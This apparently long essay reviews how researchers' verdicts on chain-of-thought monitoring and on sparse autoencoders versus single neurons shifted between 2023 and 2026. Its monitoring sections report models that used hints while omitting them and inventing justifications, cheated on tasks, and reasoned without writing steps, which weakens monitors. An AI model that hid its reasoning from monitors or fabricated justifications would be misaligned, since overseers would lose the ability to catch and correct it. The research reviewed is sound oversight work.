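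In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its chain of thought under more ordinary conditions. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences. They then cut the reasoning off early, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.

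The table shows five of the eight sets. The last two columns show how often the change to the reasoning altered the answer, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), averaged over the places where the team made the change.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | Effect of adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
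| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended most on its reasoning on the sets where it did worst without it. Reasoning also changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the larger model on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the sums became easier. The likely reason is that a more capable model can answer more questions without writing anything down.

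Two further tests supported the written reasoning. When Lanham and colleagues replaced it with rows of dots, the model did no better than with no reasoning, so the extra computing time alone did not help. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that the exact phrasing carried hidden information.

Lanham and colleagues concluded in their abstract that written reasoning can be faithful when researchers pick a suitable task and model size. This result was conditional and fairly hopeful, but it was easy to cite alongside Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a second demonstration that chains of thought are unfaithful.

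### An early rebuttal and its own mistake

By autumn 2024, nostalgebraist was noticing "casual, generalized skepticism" about chains of thought in research discussions. People sometimes acted as if only a "chump" would trust one, or didn't ask what they could learn by reading it. This is one person's impression, and nostalgebraist admitted that the post might be arguing against an imaginary opponent.

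The post's main complaint was that the experiments penalised sensible behaviour. Suppose a machine takes control of someone's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and then lets them finish a sentence about the language of Paris. "French" would be the truthful answer, but the test in which Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes would count it as unfaithful. The post also pointed out that people leave things out when they explain their own decisions, and nobody concludes that their explanations are worthless.

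This was a fair objection to treating dependence as a test of honesty, but a weaker one to the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which the post misdescribed. In that experiment, the written reasoning changed along with the answers and argued for the biased answer. The post originally said that the reasoning had stayed roughly the same while the answers varied, so even a careful critic of the verdict had mixed up the two meanings of "faithful". After a commenter objected, nostalgebraist added a note calling the account "incorrect/confused" but maintained that the overall conclusion survived.

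### Hints that the models didn't mention

The older models reasoned step by step because someone asked them to. From late 2024, companies released *reasoning models*, which they had trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In April 2025, Anthropic applied the idea behind the 2023 bias experiment to two of these, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

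The team added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or made-up metadata that contained the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, the team checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that said the information came from unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19% of the time.

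In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer. This is the most troubling result, because a reader looking for cheating would have found a plausible argument instead.

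Anthropic acknowledged that it had tested only quizzes, and that the questions weren't difficult enough to make the models reason in writing. A commenter on the forum summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* quoted the study's abstract, which still called monitoring "a promising way of noticing undesired behaviors during training and evaluations", though not enough to rule them out.

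### From a rate to a slogan

The shorter versions left out most of this. A forum post about the study, titled *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, gave as its main result that models are "unfaithful the majority of the time". That correctly summarizes how often the models mentioned the hints, but it sounds like a statement about everything they write. The headline of *Unreliable narrators*, an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, goes further than its text, which says only that the reasoning is "not always faithful".

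METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the end of this process in August 2025. In the introduction to *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, it wrote that people often use such results to "conclude the CoT is useless for analyzing and monitoring AIs". METR had some reason to emphasise how common this conclusion was, since the paper argues against it, but its account agrees with what nostalgebraist had noticed a year earlier.

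However, many researchers had never accepted the negative verdict. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 treated them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did. The sceptics thought people trusted chains of thought too much, while METR and nostalgebraist thought people trusted them too little. Both could be right if people who study AI safety had heard about the hint experiments and most people who build medical software hadn't.

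### What METR changed

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything. METR suspected that this explained much of why models didn't mention hints, and designed an experiment with hints that took work to use.

METR first reran an Anthropic hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It also found a flaw in the test, which counted a model as having used the hint if it was wrong without the hint and right with it. When METR asked Claude a set of difficult science questions twice without hints, Claude correctly answered 16 of the 52 it had missed the first time. Some of the supposedly unfaithful answers may therefore have been lucky guesses that didn't rely on the hint. Anthropic's later study corrected for guessing, though METR doubted that the correction was complete.

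To prevent guessing, METR switched to hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten. It then wrote 131 clues. Some gave the answer directly, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a short puzzle. For each clue, METR measured how reliably the model could work out the answer when it had to reply immediately. If the model almost never succeeded, METR classified the clue as requiring written reasoning.

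Models used a clue of this kind in 21,272 runs. METR found only three in which the model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue, and even then it might have solved the original problem. The models still didn't always mention that they were using a clue, but they wrote out the steps of working through it, so a reader could see what they were doing.

METR then tested whether a monitor could detect clue use without being told about the clue. It gave OpenAI's o3 model the mathematics problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked whether the solver had really solved the problem. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It caught about 99% even when the clue was so easy that the solver needed no written reasoning to use it. A chain of thought can therefore be informative even when it omits what the reader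 is looking for, presumably because a solution with missing steps doesn't look genuine.

These figures would be less impressive if clue use were rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also raise some 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That may be acceptable if someone can check each alarm easily, but not if every alarm means stopping important work.

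The experiment was also artificial. Without firm instructions, the models ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to tell the models firmly to use them. The runs with and without clues also came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart. METR said its results don't show how far anyone can rely on chains of thought in real use.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection to the hint experiments. It argues that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful, because no step-by-step narrative can include everything in a model's computation. This argument is more convincing for harmless omissions than for the invented justifications in Anthropic's cheating experiment.

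### Forty-one authors

A month before METR's study, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had shifted the focus from faithfulness to *monitorability*, or whether someone reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour. Its 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and UK AISI. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among those who endorsed it.

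Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why monitoring might work. The first is necessity. In the usual language model design, information can pass through only a limited number of steps before the model produces the next piece of text, so a longer sequence of steps has to go through the text, which serves as scratch paper. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, part of it should appear in writing. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often reason in writing even when they don't have to. Models had written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Propensity is a weaker basis for safety because training could remove the habit.

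They also explained why evidence about older models might not apply to reasoning models. Training pushed the older models to look helpful and harmless in all their output, including any explanation of their steps. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and not the reasoning, so training is less likely to remove signs of a bad intention from the reasoning. The paper included no new experiment to test this argument.

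Korbak and colleagues called monitoring imperfect and fragile. They warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done its harmful reasoning without writing it down. They wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before releasing a model. None of this contradicted the abstract of Anthropic's April study. The main difference was that Korbak and colleagues put more emphasis on what readers of a chain of thought could catch and less on what they could miss.

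### The sceptics' new evidence

For a while the reports were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, and described this as reassuring. In May, Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, speaking personally, said that AIs that deliberately misbehave "can usually be caught", for example through their chains of thought, but that this might not last.

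The situation began to change within months. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra is hard to monitor*). In the document it published with the model, OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

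In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked the decline to improvements in the models. Better underlying models could do more without written reasoning, and further training could give them more control over what they wrote. These are indirect measures of monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on UK AISI's tests of unreleased models. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

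The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models in UK AISI's tests was about 6 minutes. This bears directly on the argument from necessity, because METR's encouraging result applied to reasoning that a model couldn't do without writing, and that category has become smaller.

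New evidence also suggested that necessity offers less protection than its supporters had hoped. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available models hard problems such as diagnosing thyroid disease. In cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right answer without written reasoning, they changed one detail about the patient and measured how often the diagnosis changed.

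Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when a record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then at least (50 − 40) / 50, or 20%, of its correct answers when given the patient's sex must have depended on that detail. Bürger and colleagues used this method and found that sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

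This is compatible with METR's result. A model might need to write to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in one unwritten step. In METR's hard cases, the model needed to write to work out the clue itself. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the reasoning a monitor looks for takes many steps in a row. If they are right, monitors should be better at catching an elaborate plan than a prejudice the model can apply in one unwritten step.

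Researchers have little evidence for comparing the faithfulness of different companies' models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish different tests, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports.

### How much evidence the verdict rested on

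Access to evidence does not help much if people form their opinion from a title. Anyone could read the original papers, and people with access to the models could repeat much of the work, but the slogan still spread further than the details, and one of its best-known critics misremembered an experiment.

The failures were less independent than they appear in a list of citations. The two 2023 studies shared some authors, and Anthropic based its 2025 design on one of those studies. The three studies also measured different things, so they don't count as three failures of the same method. The 2026 diagnosis experiments came from a separate group and used a different design, so they add more to the sceptics' case than another test using hints would have.

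Work on the method never stopped. METR was using simple monitors to find models cheating in its own evaluations the same summer it complained that people considered chains of thought useless. Its rebuttal didn't overturn Anthropic's main finding, since models do omit easy hints, but it showed that the finding didn't justify a broad verdict. A cascade in the strict sense is unlikely here. Some people probably repeated the slogan without reading the studies, but good evidence was available if they looked, and the field as a whole kept reading chains of thought.

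### Why opinion changed so quickly

About two years passed between the experiments of 2023 and the joint paper, compared with almost two decades between Minsky and Papert's book and the return of neural networks. The gap was shorter partly because researchers didn't have to go back to chains of thought on purpose. Models produced them anyway, because written reasoning improves their answers. Someone using a reasoning model to write code would see its chain of thought, and sometimes find a plan to cheat in it. Researchers saw new evidence every day, so the hot stove effect was unlikely to set in.

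New models also gave people a reason to change their minds without admitting a mistake. The reasoning that Lanham and colleagues tested was about four sentences long and came from a model that nobody had trained to reason at length. By 2025 a researcher could accept every number in that study and still consider it weak evidence about current systems.

Some of the researchers who produced the sceptical results led the reassessment. Tamera Lanham, who ran the 2023 dependence experiments, co-wrote METR's rebuttal, and two of Lanham's 2023 co-authors, Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, signed the joint paper. Researchers could therefore dissent from the slogan with little risk to their reputations, since even a junior researcher could cite the field's best-known names. In the cascade model, a public signal that strong is enough to overturn a long run of rejections.

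The 41 signatures could also start a cascade in the other direction. They are not 41 independent tests, and readers who had dismissed chains of thought because of one famous study may have begun to trust them because of who signed. These three causes all operated within about a year, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. A method that is expensive to test, has no other uses and has no prominent defenders would have none of these advantages.

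People who dismissed chains of thought in 2024 relied on experiments with short explanations and easy hints. Those experiments could not have revealed the new concern that models can solve hard problems without writing anything down, so the evidence of late 2026 does not mean the earlier dismissal was justified.

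## Case history: sparse autoencoders and single neurons

If a model solves a hard problem without writing anything down, researchers have to look inside it to learn how. In 2024 the most popular tool for this was the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). By the following spring many researchers had turned against it, and some were telling colleagues that SAEs don't work. SAEs had become popular partly because researchers had given up on a simpler approach, reading a model's neurons one at a time. In late 2026 several teams disputed the verdict against single neurons as well.

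### Probes, autoencoders and steering

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* scores the text for one concept, such as harmful intent, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding the results. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, so they must already know which concept they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple network that needs no labels. It converts the activations into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and is trained to rebuild the originals from it. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded 2,304 activations into 73,728 entries, with a target of 80 to 320 nonzero at a time. Researchers call these entries *latents* and hope that each stands for one concept. *Steering* means changing the activations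 while the model runs to change what it writes, for example by turning up a single latent.

A standard way to train an SAE is to minimise

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the latents)

where λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Neither part of the formula mentions concepts. An SAE can spread one concept over several latents at no extra cost, so a low total doesn't guarantee that any single latent is meaningful.

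### Popularity before comparison

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot with the SAE latents for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, so that it brought the bridge into all its answers. In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a comic song about interpretability, Potts (2026) describes this as the moment when the whole field adopted SAEs as its main tool. Potts, who favours a rival family of methods and is not a neutral witness, points out that Anthropic hadn't compared the method with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge.

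SAEs had critics from the start of this period. A forum post, *EIS XIII* (2024), complained that Anthropic's claims for its new SAE research "oversell what was accomplished". That August, Potts wrote on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of successes to justify neglecting other options. In December, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a conference talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems. Junior researchers nevertheless told Potts that SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability.

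### January to March 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the first of the well-known negative results. It compared many methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For steering, a written instruction worked best, followed by further training of the model. For detecting concepts, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. The subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", names only SAEs, although no other method of steering through activations beat a written instruction either.

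Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, yet an automated scoring system rated the resulting latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. At the beginning of February, people on social media reacted by comparing SAE research to a famous brain-scanning study in which careless statistics had seemed to reveal activity in a dead salmon. An outsider asked on a forum how much the "dead salmon" news should change their opinion of SAEs. Several people who worked on SAEs blamed the scoring. Even a random model can have latents that respond to one particular word, which are very easy to describe. Anthropic had run a similar check on a random model in 2023 and could make little sense of the latents that didn't respond to a single word.

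Later that month, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs as aids to probing under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. The team found no consistent benefit from adding SAEs to a set of ordinary methods, and several early successes disappeared when they improved the baseline. In one comparison, SAE probes that used every word of a text won 19.6% of the time against baselines that used only the last word. When the baselines could also use every word, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. The abstract says the team "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks".

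### What Google DeepMind tested

In late March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a long forum post about their own attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones. They expected SAEs to help a probe recognize disguises that weren't in its training data. They reasoned that a probe using only a few meaningful latents should rely on the harmful intent itself, whereas a *dense* probe, which uses all the activations, might pick up accidental patterns.

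The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on 1,014 similar ones. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, disguised with new *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The scores below are the probability that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

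| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Failed to fit even the training examples | Worse than the dense probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE | About 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.04 to 0.05 below the dense probe |

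The last row suggests that the SAE discarded useful information. With a score of 0.95, the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The SAEs did help in another way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team fixed this before the main test, which also improved the data for the dense probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly favoured the dense probe, though they thought they might have found the problem without SAEs.

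The team called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the moment but keep using them as a tool. It doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. But it still thought further work was valuable, and wrote that "this is not a statement that we think SAEs are useless". The forum's curators promoted the post, partly because it seemed well calibrated about how much readers should change their minds.

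### One result bundled with an overall judgment

The post combined a new experiment with a judgment that also drew on other evidence. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments, Nanda cited failures on several other tasks, technical faults in SAEs, and a shortage of convincing successes. Nanda found it ["kinda awkward"](S5) to convey this overall change of mind together with one contributing result that was more "emotionally salient".

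Readers could misjudge the evidence in two ways. Suppose that four negative results each double the odds against SAEs: DeepMind's own probing test, the results of Wu and of Kantamneni, and an earlier one by Farrell and colleagues on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Starting from even odds, the DeepMind team would reach 16 to 1. A reader who accepts the team's judgment and then adds the other three papers as fresh evidence would count them twice and reach 128 to 1. Another reader might think the judgment rested on the probing test alone. If later persuaded that the test was irrelevant, this reader would return to even odds, even though the other three results still justify 8 to 1.

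Marks argued that the test had little to do with the main claims for SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better to new prompts than a dense probe. Marks thought the experiment was valuable, but that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability as a whole. Smith and colleagues had similarly conceded in their post that they were now much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win.

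Nanda replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept people need to detect, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find it. Later in the thread, Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to change their minds. The two therefore disagreed more about the featured experiment than about the overall judgment.

### From "not a game-changer" to "doesn't work"

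An interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga describes the aftermath in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. People were telling agarriga that SAEs don't work, implying that it was time to work on something else. The post calls this "an overcorrection", though agarriga admits that SAEs had not helped in their own research.

Even this defence of SAEs simplifies the DeepMind post. According to agarriga, the team wrote that it was stopping work on SAEs and switching to probes, but the team said it was not committing to giving up on SAEs. The new directions it named were comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models.

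Potts remembers the turn against SAEs as "shockingly abrupt". Most earlier negative evaluations had little influence, and attitudes changed only when influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. Potts calls the shift irrational and compares it to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for cutting curves.

Paying more attention to insiders can be reasonable, though. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that SAEs will transform interpretability. Outside critics might publish a negative test 60% of the time if SAEs fail to do this and 40% of the time if they succeed, so such a test lowers the 70% to 61%. A team that had invested heavily in SAEs might turn against them 50% of the time if they fail but only 10% of the time if they succeed, so its change of mind lowers the 70% to 32%. With these invented numbers, the team's reversal justifies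 a sudden loss of confidence, but only in the claim the team abandoned, which is that SAEs would transform interpretability.

### Better steering, but not better than asking

The replies mostly concerned steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that people had been choosing the wrong latents. Researchers usually pick a latent by looking at the text that activates it, but a latent that responds to a concept may have little effect on the model's output. Few latents scored highly on both response and effect. When Arad and colleagues discarded the latents with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and matched methods that learn from labelled examples.

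Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They suspected that many latents were mislabelled, because a language model had written the labels. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches. In AxBench, a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. On several forums, the relabelled latents did about as well as LoRA, a method of further training a model by adjusting a small number of added weights.

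Their steering was "still not fully competitive with prompting", the simplest baseline. They had also chosen the best steering strength for each latent, whereas by their account Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all of them. Keeping only the best matches also helped their results, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that the SAE represents well. The reply shows that AxBench underestimated what well-chosen latents can do, but it doesn't reverse the comparison with prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call it a partial rebuttal and note that prompting is hard to match because the model's developers had trained it to follow instructions.

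This rebuttal did at least reach the people it was aimed at. Arora, one of AxBench's two lead authors, asked on Twitter whether anyone had ever had a "diss track" written about their paper. Potts responded with a song that had one verse against SAEs and another against Potts's own preferred methods.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper for a machine-learning conference. They argue that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, such as detecting harmful intent, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits DeepMind's experience with the question marks. But SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that such methods could also uncover accidental patterns and bad data.

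### Nearly random autoencoders

In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues returned to the suspicion behind the dead-salmon remarks, that SAEs might score well without having learned much. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known "true" directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another design recovered 3 out of 3,200, so the failure of one design is poor evidence about another.

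They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs could still learn something. One version let each latent's direction move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Within that limit, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting one. That lets it move much closer to a real concept than chance would put it, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

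Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Earlier good scores are therefore weaker evidence for SAEs, but this doesn't show that SAEs find nothing. The conclusion has less bearing on the AxBench and DeepMind results, which compared SAEs with other methods on the same task.

### Did the whole field turn?

A yearly count of papers on SAEs would be the best test of whether the field gave up on them. Potts and agarriga both describe a sharp turn, but neither gives a count, and their impressions come mostly from the people around them. Anyone counting would also have to decide whether to include close relatives of SAEs. According to Potts, Anthropic seemed to switch from SAEs to transcoders around March 2025. Transcoders use a similar sparse list to imitate part of a model's computation, and Potts thinks the two methods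 share an underlying philosophy, but counting only SAE papers would make the switch look like abandonment. DeepMind had already expressed doubts about both methods in its post.

Comparing total citations would favor AxBench over its rebuttals, because it appeared ten months before Arad and colleagues' conference paper and sixteen months before Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, and because people also cite a benchmark when they use it. As with other rebuttals, counting how many authors cite both sides would be more informative. The introduction to Korznikov and colleagues' paper cites AxBench and the DeepMind post as negative results but doesn't cite Arad and colleagues' reply, while Jørgensen and Hansen cite AxBench and build on that reply. Two papers are too few to show how often authors cite both sides.

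SAE research continued, with papers at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still listed SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools. But in December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that over the past year Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term project of breaking models down into understandable parts. The reasons included an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour and the declining value of reading chains of thought.

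Potts describes doubts spreading beyond SAEs. In December 2025 a group led by Nanda argued in a post that interpretability should aim for practical progress instead of completely reverse-engineering large models. Potts says the post made many acquaintances more sceptical of interpretability as a whole, although its main target was one very ambitious goal.

### The older verdict on neurons

A *neuron* is a single unit in a network that responds to some pattern. In a language model, it adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations, scaled by how strongly it responds. Early interpretability researchers hoped to understand networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated patterns. The most famous one, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts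 than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap. On that theory, single neurons are the wrong thing to study, and an SAE might separate the overlapping combinations.

Shone and Dunlap cite six works from 2020 to 2023 for the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things or are hard to explain. These include *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced the image-model examples, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Anthropic promoted SAEs. *Towards Monosemanticity* used neurons as the baseline that SAEs had to beat, so it contributed to neurons' poor reputation as it helped make SAEs popular.

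Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks the field misread this evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) returns to the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019 and supposed that later neurons would recover the car signal. According to Cammarata, none do, and nobody seems to have published a second example of the right kind. The old image model's last layer had almost no understandable neurons, but when Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with later improvements to its design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to understand.

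Language models produced an even larger change in the numbers.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | Score out of 14 for how well a person could explain a neuron in a one-layer model | The median neuron scored 0 |
| An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, 2023 | Share of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure | About 1.7% |
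| Cammarata, 2026 | Share of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B with one main job | Roughly 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | How often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

These figures measure different things. A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations, so a neuron with an unrelated function on each side counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two sides are independent, about 81% of neurons are clean on both. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and says the percentage depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

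Shone and Dunlap got their result by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. From its activations alone, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions.

Other researchers had begun to reconsider neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for describing a model's computation. Arora and Wu had led the work on AxBench a year earlier.

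Neurons may also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also did worse than such classifiers in DeepMind's test, so anyone who rejected SAEs for that reason has the same reason to reject neurons, although neurons need no extra training.

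*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay published in November by Cammarata's colleagues, reported that keeping only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the active part of each layer raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objected that these sparsity figures came from one model, and tested 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with 37.9% in the smallest) but about twenty times as many in total. This matters for following a large model's computation neuron by neuron, but it doesn't test whether each neuron has one job, the claim that the title *LLMs are not already clean* appears to reject.

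### Putting the four questions to both verdicts

Anyone with modest computing power could repeat the tests on SAEs, because Google DeepMind had released a large collection of trained ones, called Gemma Scope. It was harder to find out whether better SAEs would do better. Potts estimates that retraining the Gemma Scope collection would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone. Neurons were easier to examine, since any model with public weights contains them, but most people probably knew them through a few memorable examples.

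The failures were less independent than they appear from the list of papers. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and another member of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper on forgetting dangerous knowledge. AxBench came from a separate group but also used Gemma Scope, so a weakness in those SAEs could have affected several of the results. For neurons, Olah or Cammarata co-wrote four of the six works that Shone and Dunlap cite, though those four studied different models in different ways.

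Researchers kept working on SAEs after March 2025, but they neglected neurons for longer. Shone and Dunlap say few of today's tools use neurons. People who had moved on to SAEs had less reason to look at the neurons of newer models, which may be why nobody noticed sooner that these neurons had become easier to understand.

The rebuttals improved the case for steering with SAEs, but none overturned DeepMind's detection result or outperformed a written instruction. The evidence therefore supports a negative verdict only on using SAEs to detect and steer known concepts, and leaves their value for discovery open. The DeepMind team changed its mind because of shared evidence. The people who told agarriga that SAEs don't work may have been following that team, but nobody has asked them what they had read or tested.

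The case against the verdict on neurons is only weeks or months old and rests on work by a few groups using different measures. Even if Cammarata is right, an information cascade doesn't explain the original mistake well, because the people who first studied the evidence, including Cammarata, believed the verdict themselves.
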